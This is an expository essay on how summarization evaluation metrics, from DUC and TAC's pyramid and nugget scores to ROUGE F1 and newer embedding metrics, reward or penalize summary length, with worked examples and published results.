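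Passonneau and Nenkova write that they don't believe in a single ideal size for a summary, and the formula reflects this by grading how well a summary's units were chosen, however many it has. A unit that appears in none of the references has a weight of zero but still counts towards the number of units, so irrelevant content lowers the score.

A later version keeps the numerator and changes the denominator to the highest total possible with as many units as an average reference contains. For Philippine Airlines, Passonneau and Nenkova put that average at 15 units, and the best 15 have a total weight of 40. The two versions give very different results for some invented summaries of the same articles:

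| Summary | Units | Total weight | Score, same number of units | Score, average reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two heaviest units | 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| The example above | 6 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| A fairly good full-length summary | 15 | 35 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The same with five irrelevant units added | 20 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Every unit in the pyramid | 35 | 65 | 1.00 | 1.63 |

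The first row shows how to exploit the original score, which in effect behaves like precision. A system can get full marks by reporting only the two facts it is surest of, in a dozen words, and every further unit risks lowering that score. The average-reference version prevents this but behaves more like recall, so systems can exploit it by writing more. It has no penalty for irrelevant units, and a summary that is long enough can score above 1.

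DUC 2005 was the first campaign to try the pyramid method on a large scale. According to Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005*, NIST's official measures that year were the assessors' ratings and ROUGE recall, while Columbia University led the pyramid evaluation as an exploratory effort. The annotators computed both versions of the pyramid score. DUC 2006 and the later TAC campaigns used the average-reference version. This version also saves work because annotators don't have to count the units that match nothing.

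Both versions measure length in content units, not words, so neither penalizes padding. A summary that takes 100 words to convey six units scores the same as one that takes 40. The count also depends on how finely the annotators divide the text. Passonneau and Nenkova, working separately, found 33 and 37 units in the Philippine Airlines summaries before they agreed on 35. Their separate annotations gave similar scores, 0.97 and 0.94 for the best human summary and 0.82 and 0.74 for the weakest.

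### The nugget score: 100 characters per fact

NIST also ran the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a campaign for search systems. In 2003 its question-answering track added questions that ask for a description of a person or thing, which a system answers with a collection of facts. For each question, an assessor listed these facts, called nuggets, and marked each one "vital" or "okay".

Recall was easy to compute from this list, but precision was not, because assessors couldn't consistently count all the facts in an answer. TREC got around this as the ten-facts example did, by assuming a length per fact. It gave each answer an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for every nugget it contained:

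recall = vital nuggets found / all vital nuggets

allowance = 100 × (vital nuggets found + okay nuggets found)

precision = 1 if the answer fits the allowance, otherwise allowance / length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The value of β determines how much recall matters relative to precision. At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary F1. TREC used β = 5 in 2003 and β = 3 from 2004 on.

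For example, a question might have five vital nuggets. One answer contains three of them and two okay nuggets in 500 characters, which equals its allowance. Another contains four vital nuggets and the same two okay ones but uses 2,000 characters, so its precision is 0.30.

| | Short answer (500 characters) | Long answer (2,000 characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.30 |
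| F at β = 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| F at β = 3 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| F at β = 5 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The short answer wins easily with equal weights, but the long one wins with either of TREC's weights, even though it needed 1,500 extra characters for one more vital nugget. At β = 3, the long answer could grow to about 2,850 characters before losing its lead. A system that can't reliably identify the important sentences should therefore add many extra ones. Systems can also gain a little from okay nuggets. These don't count towards recall, but each one adds 100 characters to the allowance, so an okay nugget that takes only 40 characters leaves 60 for other text.

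The nugget score is based on the assumption that the right length for an answer depends on how many good facts it contains. An answer with two good facts may run to 200 characters, and one with ten may run to 1,000. Because the score counts characters, it penalizes padding, which the pyramid score does not, but the high value of β makes the penalty weak.

### A fault, a resource or a denominator

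The formulas give conflicting results for the two systems in the ten-facts example, where A found three facts in 50 words and B found five in 150. We again assume that a fact takes ten words, which makes the reference 100 words long, and that a word has five letters. For BLEU and ROUGE, we count facts instead of n-grams. We also treat all ten facts as equally important.

| Formula | System A | System B |
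|---|---|---|
| BLEU (precision × brevity penalty) | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE (recall) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Pyramid, same number of units | 0.60 | at most 0.50 |
| Pyramid, average reference | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Nugget score at β = 3 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

System B wins under every formula except the original pyramid score, but for different reasons. BLEU treats a departure from the reference length as a fault, so System A loses despite having almost twice B's precision, because it stopped at half the reference's length. Under NIST's 2002 bonus, the fault was using all the words allowed.

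ROUGE recall and the average-reference pyramid score reward content and don't penalize length, which makes sense if every system has the same length limit. The original pyramid score divides by length, so a system can lose points for the units it includes but not for those it leaves out. The nugget score also divides by length, but only when an answer exceeds its allowance, and the result has little weight in the final score.

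Only the formulas that treat length as a resource need an externally set limit. If ROUGE cut summaries off at 50 words, system A would keep all three of its facts and its recall of 0.30. System B would keep one or two of its five facts, assuming they are spread evenly over its 150 words, so A would score higher.

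## 2004 to 2011: hard limits, truncation and no bonus

For DUC 2004, NIST stopped trying to put a value on each word saved and instead modelled an application with a fixed amount of time or space for each summary. Such an application can't use text beyond the limit, and a shorter summary leaves some of the time or space unused. NIST therefore truncated summaries at the limit before scoring and gave no bonus for shorter ones.

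DUC 2004 limited very short summaries of one article to 75 bytes, including spaces and punctuation. The limit was 665 bytes for short summaries, which either summarized a set of about ten articles or used them to answer a question like "Who is Stephen Hawking?" NIST derived both limits from the human summaries of DUC 2003, whose writers had aimed at 10 and 100 words. The limits allow 7.5 bytes per word for the very short summaries and 6.65 for the longer ones, presumably because people drop short words like "the" from very short summaries.

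NIST truncated the human reference summaries as well as the system summaries. The ROUGE settings that Over and Yen show cut both at the same byte length. This mattered most in the two tasks based on Arabic news, where people had written the references to word targets because their instructions predated the byte limits.

A year earlier, the bonus had separated Systems 22 and 26, which covered the same share of the reference, System 22 in about two sentences and System 26 in about five. Under the new rule, they would have tied.

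### Why recall works when everyone has the same room

Suppose every system writes L words and the reference contains R facts. A system that includes m of those facts has a recall of m/R and a density of m/L facts per word. L and R are the same for everyone, so the system with the higher recall also has the higher density. If facts take up about the same number of words in every summary, then each summary contains the same total number of facts, n, and:

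precision = m/n

F1 = 2m/(n + R)

All these scores now depend only on m, so they rank the systems in the same order. In the ten-facts example, the rankings differed because n was 5 for system A and 15 for system B. A system can still score higher by expressing each fact in fewer words, which leaves room for another, but most people would consider that a skill.

The argument assumes that everyone fills the space, even a system with nothing useful left to add. NIST partly guarded against padding by separately asking assessors in its manual evaluation how much useless, confusing or repetitive text they would remove.

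Recall agreed well with human judgment under the limits. Over and Yen report correlations between ROUGE-1 and coverage of 0.84 for summaries of document sets and 0.95 for the "Who is X?" summaries. Coverage is itself a kind of recall, so DUC 2005 offers a better test. Its assessors rated how well the information in each summary answered the question, without comparing the summary to a reference. Dang found a rank correlation of 0.90 between those ratings and ROUGE-2 recall across the automatic systems. But NIST didn't score the same systems without a limit, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement is due to the limit.

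TAC 2008 limited summaries to 100 words in its main summarization task, but a pilot task on opinions in blogs allowed 7,000 characters per question, not counting spaces (NIST's *TAC 2008 Opinion Summarization Task Guidelines* (2008)). That is over 1,200 words at the word length implied by the 2004 limit. *Overview of the 2008 Text Analysis Conference* (Dang, 2008) lists content recall as the measure for the 100-word summaries, but a combination of recall and precision for the opinion summaries. With such a loose limit, recall alone would have favored the longest summaries.

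### The limits year by year

| Campaign | Limit | What the summary covered |
|---|---|---|
| DUC 2004 | 75 bytes | One article |
| DUC 2004 | 665 bytes | About 10 articles |
| DUC 2005 | 250 words | A complex question, 25 to 50 articles |
| DUC 2006 | 250 words | A complex question, 25 articles |
| DUC 2007, main task | 250 words | A complex question, 25 articles |
| DUC 2007, pilot task | 100 words | News updates, 7 to 10 articles |
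| TAC 2008 and 2009 | 100 words | News updates |
| TAC 2010 and 2011 | 100 words | News on set categories of event, 10 articles, with updates |

NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* (2005) set the length limit in words instead of bytes, and defined a word as anything between two spaces. It kept truncation and again ruled out a bonus. The same rules applied in 2006, according to Dang's *Overview of DUC 2006* (2006), and in the main task of 2007.

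The 2007 pilot task asked for summaries that would update a reader who had already seen earlier articles. NIST's *DUC 2007 Update Summary Task* (2007), the instructions for the writers of the reference summaries, describes someone who wants to keep up with a story but may be on the go with only a mobile device. This scenario is close to the fixed space that NIST had imagined in 2004.

TAC continued the 100-word update summaries and dropped the 250-word task. NIST's *TAC 2009 Summarization Track* (2009) gives the length as about 100 words, and its *TAC 2010 Summarization Track* (2010) as 100. *A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries* (Hong, Conroy and colleagues, 2014) describes truncation at 100 words as the rule in all four TAC years from 2008 to 2011. NIST's *TAC 2011 Guided Summarization Task Guidelines* (2011) confirms that in 2011 NIST cut every summary to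 100 words before any assessor saw it.

The rules for the 2007 pilot and for TAC 2011 omit the explicit ban on a bonus for shorter summaries. The omission made no difference, since TAC's version of the pyramid score did not reward brevity.

### What 250 words showed about fluency

Dang concluded that the relatively generous limit of 250 words in DUC 2005 showed how hard it was for systems to write fluently. Assessors graded each summary from 1 to 5 on grammar, lack of repetition, clarity of reference (whether readers can tell who "he" is), focus, and structure. The 31 systems generally did well on grammar and avoiding repetition, but they struggled with reference and focus and did very poorly on structure.

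NIST's baseline copied the first 250 words of the most recent article. Assessors rated it above every participating system on the last four of those qualities, unsurprisingly, since a journalist had written it. It came 29th of 32 on content. The system closest to it on structure, from the Italian institute ITC-irst, also picked a single article and printed sentences from it in their original order. The top-ranked system for content was at the bottom for grammar.

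Length probably matters here because a 100-word news summary has only a few sentences, while a 250-word one has perhaps ten, which have to follow from each other. Dang (2007) noted that the 250-word task required systems to structure the summary. But DUC 2005 had no shorter summaries of the same articles for comparison, and the task had also changed. Even some of the 665-byte summaries from 2004 that Over and Yen print are close to unreadable.

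In 2006 NIST added a score for overall responsiveness, which took both content and readability into account. Many assessors found it helpful to ask themselves, "How much money would I pay for this summary?" These are the average scores of the baseline and two systems, all under the same limit:

| DUC 2006, scale of 1 to 5 | Baseline | System 27 | System 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | 4.22 | 3.28 | 1.80 |
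| Content responsiveness | 2.04 | 3.08 | 2.94 |
| Overall responsiveness | 2.00 | 2.84 | 2.16 |

System 27 came first on both content and overall responsiveness. System 10 was a close third on content but only 19th overall. The length limit had made their content scores comparable, but those scores didn't measure overall quality, so NIST needed a judge who looked at the whole text to tell the two systems apart.

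The limit also influenced what people put into the references. In 2005 the person who set each question specified whether the answer should be general or specific. The assessors told NIST that the size limit had affected what they included much more than this instruction did. Some of the "specific" summaries were very general because there was so much material and so little space. Two of the ten assessors ignored the instruction, and NIST dropped it the next year.

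### Sentences cut in the middle

A hard cut can fall in the middle of a word or sentence. One of the 2004 summaries that Over and Yen print ends with "disarmamen", and another, about the American general Wesley Clark, ends with "his determination to defeat". A limit in words keeps the last word whole but still breaks sentences. Hong and colleagues collected 100-word summaries from a dozen systems that copy sentences from news articles, and found that almost all the final sentences had been cut off.

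Assessors could still give a truncated summary a high score. In 2006, system 27's summary of the debate about global warming stopped in the middle of a comparison with the last ice age, after the number "18,000". The assessor gave it 3 for content and the full 5 for overall responsiveness. This single example doesn't show how much broken endings lowered scores on average.

The unit of the limit also affects scores. With 665 bytes, a system whose words average six bytes including the space can write about 111 words, while one whose words average seven can write 95. Hong and colleagues point out that such differences noticeably affect ROUGE, especially recall. A word limit removes the difference, but it lets a system use longer words without using up more of the limit. Under NIST's definition a hyphenated compound counts as one word, so a program could in principle have gained space by joining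 words with hyphens. A byte limit fits NIST's reasoning about a fixed space better, because longer words take up more of a screen, but a word limit fits the score better, because ROUGE counts words.

The TAC 2011 guidelines called for complete sentences and specified that summaries would be truncated at 100 words. To satisfy both, a team had to end its last sentence at or before the limit, which usually left some of the space unused.

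### Programs built to fill the space

CLASSY, a summarizer from the IDA Center for Computing Sciences and the University of Maryland, left NIST to truncate its summaries. *CLASSY 2007 at DUC 2007* (Conroy, Schlesinger and O'Leary, 2007) describes a program that adds sentences until their total length reaches or passes the target, then looks for an order in which neighbouring sentences share as many terms as possible. Earlier versions chose the first sentence before ordering the others. For 2007, the team instead put the lowest-scoring sentence last, so that truncation would remove the end of that sentence.

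The program also trimmed clauses and phrases from the sentences it selected. On the 2006 data, it scored 0.101 on ROUGE-2 with all its linguistic preparation and 0.095 without it. Some of that gain must come from removing datelines and similar clutter, which also frees space.

Other researchers made the limit part of the method itself. Gillick, Favre and Hakkani-Tür (2008), in *The ICSI Summarization System at TAC 2008*, treat summarization as a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag. The items are sentences and the size of the bag is the word limit:

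maximize Σ wᵢcᵢ, subject to Σ lⱼsⱼ < L

Here cᵢ is 1 if the summary contains concept i and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the value of that concept. The variable sⱼ is 1 if the program selects sentence j and 0 if not, lⱼ is the length of that sentence, and L is the limit. Further constraints ensure that a concept counts only if a selected sentence contains it. The team used pairs of adjacent words as concepts and valued each pair by the number of input articles that contained it. This is an integer linear program, which standard software can usually solve exactly and quickly.

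Suppose the limit is 100 words and the candidates are a 60-word sentence worth 15 points and two 45-word sentences worth 10 each, with no concepts in common. A program that picks sentences in order of value per word takes the long sentence, has no room for another, and stops at 15. The integer program takes the two shorter ones for 20. CLASSY's approach would take the long sentence and let NIST cut the next one after 40 words, for a total of almost 24 if the value is spread evenly over the sentence. Truncation removes the benefit of submitting a summary that is a page too long, but a team that avoids broken sentences still gives up some content.

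Gillick and colleagues mention two forerunners from 2007. McDonald also used an integer program, with one term that rewarded relevance and another that penalized repetition. Yih and colleagues searched approximately for the summary whose words had the highest total probability. The 2008 program needed no penalty for repetition because it counted each concept's value only once, so repeating a concept used up words under the length limit without adding value.

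The team submitted a second version that could also choose shortened sentences, for example without subordinate clauses. These are the two versions' scores on the initial summaries, before the updates:

| TAC 2008 | Whole sentences only | Shortened sentences allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Pyramid score | 0.345 | 0.324 |
| Linguistic quality (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.02 |
| Overall responsiveness (1 to 5) | 2.69 | 2.24 |
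| Rank by overall responsiveness, of 58 | 9 | 28 |

The second version had the best ROUGE-2 score of any system, but the assessors liked it much less. Gillick and colleagues looked at the summaries with poor marks for language and found badly formed sentences in nearly 65% of those from the second version. Judging by the pyramid score, the shortening also didn't bring in more of the content that people considered important. The harm was not uniform, since the two versions scored almost the same for overall responsiveness on the update summaries (2.17 and 2.15).

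They also tested how high a 100-word summary could score on ROUGE. They gave the program the word pairs from the human references and had it select the sentences that matched the most. Its summaries scored 0.199 on ROUGE-2, while summaries written by people scored between 0.110 and 0.132. No assessor read the program's summaries, but they were probably not much better than the human ones.

### When the limit isn't the same for everyone

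In 2006 NIST accidentally cut some summaries to fewer than 250 words before both the human and the automatic evaluation. Dang names five systems whose scores may be too low as a result. When NIST repeated the automatic evaluation with correctly cut summaries, the ROUGE-2 scores of two of them, systems 8 and 15, rose significantly. The official human ratings were still based on the wrongly shortened summaries, and system 8 ranked 32nd of 35 in overall responsiveness.

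Once researchers began scoring summaries themselves, nobody was responsible for truncating them. The DUC 2004 articles remained the usual test for generic summaries of document sets, because later campaigns had moved on to other tasks. Hong and colleagues list the choices each researcher had to make when running ROUGE. A researcher could leave the summary as it was, or cut it at 100 words or 665 bytes. A researcher could also keep or drop very common words, choose whether to reduce words to their stems, and report recall, precision or F1.

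The 2004 version of CLASSY was the best official entry that year, so later papers often compared their results with it. Hong and colleagues found its ROUGE-1 recall reported as 39.1%, 38.3% and 30.8%. They don't say which settings caused the differences, and the lowest figure is probably due more to dropping common words than to length.

They then scored twelve systems with identical settings, cutting every summary at 100 words. CLASSY's 2004 version got 37.6%. The scores ran from 35.3% for a simple program based on word frequency to 39.8% for the best of the newer systems. That 4.5-point range was smaller than the 8.3-point difference between the published scores for CLASSY alone.

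Even the two higher published figures for CLASSY, 38.3% and 39.1%, are far enough apart to change a conclusion. The Berkeley integer program scored 38.4% in the common test, so it would appear to beat CLASSY if compared with the first figure and lose if compared with the second. When both were scored with the same settings, the integer program led by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Only two of the newer systems significantly outperformed CLASSY's 2004 version on ROUGE-1, and only one did on ROUGE-2. Hong and colleagues published the summaries along with the scores, so anyone with a new system can score it and the others under the same rules.

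## 2011 to 2023: research drops the word limit

NIST could cut every summary at the same point because it ran the evaluation. Sentence compression, the related task of shortening a single sentence, had no such campaign, and most of its researchers assumed that the system should determine how much to delete. In 2011, Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch warned in *Evaluating sentence compression* that many published comparisons of these systems were invalid, because the system that appeared better had often just deleted less.

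### A warning from sentence compression

The compression rate is the length of the shortened sentence as a percentage of the original. Napoles and colleagues took a leading program that shortens sentences by deleting words and ran it on 250 sentences at a range of rates. People graded the results from 1 to 5 for how much of the meaning was left and, separately, for grammar. Both grades fell linearly as the sentences got shorter. To check that the program wasn't at fault, the researchers also shortened 50 sentences by hand. Those grades fell too, and fastest below a rate of 40%, where even a careful writer has few unnecessary words left to cut. A difference of five percentage points in the rate could change a grade by as much as 0.1.

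They then repeated a published comparison. Clarke and Lapata had reported that their program beat one by McDonald, but theirs had kept about ten points more of each sentence. Napoles and colleagues ran both programs on 100 sentences at the same rate:

| | Meaning | Grammar | Compression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published: Clarke and Lapata | 3.76 | 3.53 | 78.4 |
| As published: McDonald | 3.50 | 3.17 | 68.5 |
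| Retest: Clarke and Lapata | 3.83 | 3.66 | 64.1 |
| Retest: McDonald | 3.94 | 3.87 | 64.2 |

The order reversed, although the new differences were not statistically significant. Length may not explain the whole change. A ten-point difference in rate would account for about 0.2, at 0.1 per five points, but the published leads were 0.26 for meaning and 0.36 for grammar. The retest also used new judges and a new implementation of Clarke and Lapata's program. The new judges clearly affected the scores, since McDonald's program gained 0.7 for grammar without being changed.

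They also overstate another example, which concerns whole documents made of shortened sentences. They say that a difference of about five points in the compression rate adds 80 words, but their own figures, 20 sentences of 24 words each, give about 25.

Napoles and colleagues proposed a strict rule. A researcher may claim that system A beats system B only if A does better at the same rate, or if A's output is shorter and at least as good. The rule does not settle the usual disputed case, in which the longer output is also better. In the ten-facts example, where the longer summary also has more of the facts, neither system could claim a win. Such systems can be compared by running them again at equal rates. Cohn and Lapata had done this in 2009, after noticing that their output was 15 points longer than McDonald's. They reduced it to about his rate and still scored higher on automatic measures.

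### F1 takes over from the limit

Most summarizers before 2015 took the summary's length as a setting. Later neural summarizers write one word at a time and can learn to produce an end marker when the summary is complete. Sun and colleagues date the change to the headline generator in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Rush, Chopra and Weston, 2015), but that system still used a length fixed in advance. Rush and colleagues cut its output at 75 bytes for the DUC 2004 test, and on their own headline data they tuned the systems to the average headline length.

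A year later, *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) dropped the limit. Its models could write headlines of up to 30 words but, without any length tuning, averaged about eight, while the real headlines averaged 8.7. A model that has learned typical headline length from millions of examples doesn't obviously need an outside limit.

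Nallapati and colleagues gave two reasons for also changing the score from recall to F1. Recall under a length limit makes results hard to compare because the chosen limit varies between collections of texts, and recall without a limit unfairly favours longer summaries. F1, they wrote, "solves this problem since it can penalize longer summaries" without imposing a length.

The same paper shows how much the score influences what a team submits. The official score for the DUC 2004 test was still recall at 75 bytes, so Nallapati and colleagues blocked the end marker and forced the model to write exactly 30 words, and the cut-off removed the excess. The models had written eight words when precision counted.

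They also introduced the data set on which most later systems competed, about 300,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article has one reference, made up of the highlights the news site printed with it, and the references average 53 words. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) repeated the argument that neural models can learn when to stop. It also reported that its summaries, always three sentences long, lost precision under F1, and suggested that adjusting their length might raise the score. *Get To The Point* (2017) already treated F1 as the standard way to report ROUGE. According to Sun and colleagues, the rest of the field adopted F1 without further discussion.

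Sun and colleagues object to the belief that F1 makes free-length summaries comparable, not to free length itself. They cite earlier research in which people wanted summaries of different lengths depending on what they were looking for, and the SUMMAC tests, where analysts judged relevance more accurately from free-length summaries than from 10% ones.

F1 does penalize length, but only when an added word's chance of matching the reference is below half the current F1. Counted in words, F1 is 2m/(n + R), where m is the number of matching words, n the length of the summary and R that of the reference, so adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is greater than m/(n + R). Suppose a 53-word summary matches 19 words of a 53-word reference, for an F1 of 0.36. Another word raises the expected F1 if it has more than an 18% chance of matching. If the system adds 20 words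 and only five of them match, precision falls from 0.36 to 0.33, but F1 rises to 0.38. When a summary is as long as its reference, extra words lower F1 only if they match less than half as often as the words already there.

The length that maximizes F1 can therefore be well above the length of the reference. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) measured this for headlines. The usual baseline copies the first eight words of the text, about the length of a real headline. Copying the first 18 words gave the highest F1, 4.2 points above the eight-word version, though no reader would want a headline that is simply cut off after 18 words. The paper proposes that researchers report the average length of their output and compare only systems in the same length bracket. This is close to what Napoles and colleagues had recommended, but it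 provides no way to compare systems in different brackets.

### Five points for writing more

Sun and colleagues measured how F1 changes as summaries get longer. They had four programs summarize the CNN and Daily Mail articles at many lengths. One copies the opening of the article, and another picks sentences at random. TextRank picks the sentences most similar to the rest of the article. The pointer-generator is a neural model, which they forced to write more or less than it otherwise would. For all four, F1 rose steeply at first and then declined slowly. No program's score improved beyond about 100 words, nearly twice the length of the average reference.

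They then collected the output of 16 systems, most of them from recent papers. The systems' average summary lengths ran from 43 to 85 words, a range in which scores still rise with length. The random sentence picker scored 0.245 at 43 words and 0.296 at 85, a gain of five points from length alone, while the scores of the 16 systems spanned only ten points.

Their remedy is to divide each system's F1 by the F1 of the random picker at the same average length. A result of 1.30 means that the system does 30% better than chance for its length. They considered and rejected a penalty for departing from the reference's length, like BLEU's brevity penalty, because it assumes that the reference has the ideal length. These are some of their results:

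| System | Words | F1 | Random F1 at that length | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up (neural) | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.52 |
| Latent model, whole sentences | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.38 |
| Latent model, compressed sentences | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.47 |
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.35 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.40 |
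| TextRank, up to 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.26 |
| TextRank, up to 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.33 |

Length doesn't explain the bottom-up system's lead. It has the highest F1 although it writes fewer words than most of its rivals, and it stays near the top after normalisation. But normalisation changes other conclusions. Many papers had reported neural systems that lost to the first three sentences of the article. Those three sentences made the longest summaries in the comparison, and normalisation moves them from fourth place to 11th. The latent model picks sentences from the article, and its second version then compresses them. Compression lowers F1 by almost five points, but after normalisation the compressed version rises from 14th place to third and the uncompressed one falls from third to sixth.

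TextRank provides a check on the normalisation method because the two versions compared are the same program with different length settings. The 71-word version beats the 50-word version by 1.8 points of F1 before normalisation but trails it by seven percentage points afterwards. Sun and colleagues conclude that the system with shorter summaries appears more effective, but a correction that isolated skill at choosing sentences should have produced a tie.

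Between 50 and 71 words, the random picker's F1 score rose by 11% and TextRank's by 5%. TextRank gained less because a system with a high F1 needs better extra words to keep improving, and it has already used its best sentences. Any program that copies sentences without repeating them must also score the same as the random picker once it prints the whole article, so its advantage has to shrink eventually. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a system can beat chance by a wide margin more easily when its summaries are short.

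The size of the correction also depends on how the random picker works. In the main results, it chose only whole sentences. In an appendix, it could cut its last sentence to reach the exact length, and the 50-word TextRank's lead over the other version fell from 7.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

A random baseline corrects only for a system's average length, so a system that writes 30 words about a simple story and 90 about a complicated one gets the same correction as one that always writes 60. The baseline's sentences are grammatical and mostly true because they come from the article. A neural system's sentences may be neither, and dividing one ROUGE score by the other won't reveal that. The ratio also doesn't show how long a summary should be.

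### Human raters reward length too

Sun and colleagues also ran a pilot with crowd workers, who graded six systems' summaries of 60 news articles on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the systems, average length correlated with informativeness at 0.96. The system with the shortest summaries, at 31 words, scored 2.96, and the one with the longest, at 79 words, scored 3.36.

The first test compared only six systems, and the longer summaries might have come from better systems. A second test ruled out that explanation by using a single program that copied the openings of articles at four lengths. Informativeness scores rose from 4.13 at an average of 38 words to 5.22 at 93. This is reasonable, since the question was how well the summary captures the article's key points, and without a word limit a longer summary can cover more of them.

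The researchers had included questions about verbosity and unnecessary content, which might have favoured shorter summaries. Systems with longer summaries did slightly better on those too, but with six systems the correlations with length (0.73 and 0.64) were not significant.

To correct the informativeness grades for length, Sun and colleagues divided each by the grade for an article's opening of the same length. This nearly reversed the ranking. The rank correlation between length and informativeness went from 0.94 to −0.94, so the corrected grades depend on length as much as the original ones did. The grades for the systems and the openings also weren't on the same scale. One of the six systems copied the first three sentences of each article, so its corrected grade should have been close to 1, but it was 0.67. The workers who graded the openings had compared them with a reference instead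 of the article, and they gave higher grades.

Changing the graders' instructions can have a larger effect than any such formula. In RoSE, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the same pool of workers favoured longer summaries when grading against the article and shorter ones when grading against the reference. Both grades were meant to measure whether a summary contained the important content, yet their correlation was −0.247. ROUGE F1 scores differed little despite the difference in length, with 45.5 for GSum's summaries and 45.2 for GLOBAL's much shorter ones.

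Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a general language model that had not been trained on these references, together with three other models:

| | Words | Grade against the article | Grade against the reference | Reference facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% |
| BART | 69.5 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% |
| T0 | 61.6 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% |
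| Reference | 54.9 | 2.94 | – | – |

GPT-3 and BART happened to write summaries of the same length, so length can't explain why raters who had the article preferred GPT-3, or why BART did better when compared with the reference. Equal length makes a comparison fairer, but someone still has to decide what the judges should look for. The references were the shortest texts and got the lowest grades. Their brevity may be one reason, but they are also lists of highlights, which read less smoothly than a paragraph.

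Liu and colleagues suspect that raters followed general tastes that had little to do with the article. In a small case study of four raters, the grades each rater gave with the article agreed more with their own grades given without it (0.404) than with other raters' grades for the same task (0.188). The researchers recommend reporting length as a separate aspect of quality. Readers can then see the length, but they still have to weigh a longer, fuller summary against a shorter one.

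Part of the trouble is that nobody had told the systems or the raters what the summary was for. For *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues asked people to summarize 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. At least three of the five people agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article when they had no further instructions, and on 1.4 when the summary had to answer three given questions. From reading the summaries, Kryściński and colleagues also found that people without questions tended to write more without adding information, though they don't give a measurement for this. This suggests that a stated purpose can restrain length somewhat even without a word limit.

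### One set of references for every length

Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, wanted to return to testing each system at several lengths, as DUC had done in 2001 and 2002. NIST had stopped doing this partly because of the cost of writing references at every length, and partly because the ranking of systems seemed to change little. Shapira and colleagues found that the ranking changed more than people remembered. In the 2001 data, the rank correlation between the human scores at 50 and 400 words was 0.61, and the system that came first at 50 words was sixth at 200 and 400.

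To see whether the extra references were necessary, they scored summaries of every length with ROUGE recall against references of a single length and compared the results with NIST's human coverage scores. In the 2001 data, the ROUGE-1 correlation averaged 0.86 across the four lengths when the references matched the summaries in length, 0.87 with only the 50-word references, and 0.82 with only the 400-word references. In the 2002 data, the 50-word references again gave a slightly higher correlation than matching ones for ROUGE-1, but the correlation for ROUGE-2 was 0.05 lower.

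A short reference works because it contains what its author considered most important, and a good 400-word summary ought to contain that too. Scoring against one reference also makes it possible to plot how much recall each system gains from each additional 100 words. One of the 2001 systems scored lower at 400 words than its rivals did at 200. That comparison is fair despite the different lengths because the shorter summaries scored higher, which satisfies the rule Napoles and colleagues had proposed.

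Comparisons where the longer summary wins are still hard to interpret, and Shapira and colleagues calculated each of their correlations among summaries of the same length. All of their evidence also comes from systems from 2001 and 2002, the only ones with human scores at several lengths. The method requires systems that can write to a requested length, which few neural summarizers could do in 2018.

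### Newer metrics and a partial correction

By 2023 researchers had many alternatives to ROUGE. Some compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent word meanings, so that a synonym can count as a match. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) tested 14 metrics, some based on matching words and others on embeddings. They used summaries that three neural models wrote of articles from three data sets. When they grouped the summaries by article and reference length, most metrics gave higher scores to the longer summaries within each group.

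Longer summaries might of course be better. To find out, Guo and Vosoughi shuffled the summaries, so that the metrics compared each one with the reference for some other article. Nothing in a shuffled summary is right except by accident. They then estimated how much a score changes when a summary moves up by ten percentiles in length. These are the results for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, on a scale of 0 to 100:

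| Metric | Correct reference | Reference for another article |
|---|---|---|
| chrF (runs of letters) | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| MoverScore (embeddings) | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore (embeddings) | 0.27 | −0.42 |

Almost two thirds of the gain in ROUGE-1 remains when the summary is about an unrelated topic, presumably because any longer text contains more common words. Almost none of the gain in ROUGE-2 remains, since word pairs rarely match by chance. BERTScore instead penalizes long unrelated texts, so a single length correction could not suit all these metrics.

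Guo and Vosoughi note that the problem would disappear if every summary were as long as its reference. They didn't want to control what the models wrote, so they adjusted the scores afterwards. A statistical model predicts the score at the summary's actual length and at the reference's length, and the adjustment removes a share α of the difference:

adjusted score = s − α × s × (predicted at actual length − predicted at reference length) / predicted at actual length

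Suppose a summary scores 42, and the model predicts 40 at its actual length and 36 at the reference's length. Correcting for the whole difference (α = 1) multiplies the score by 36/40, which gives 37.8. But some of the difference reflects real quality, and Guo and Vosoughi got the best results with α = 1/4, which gives about 41.

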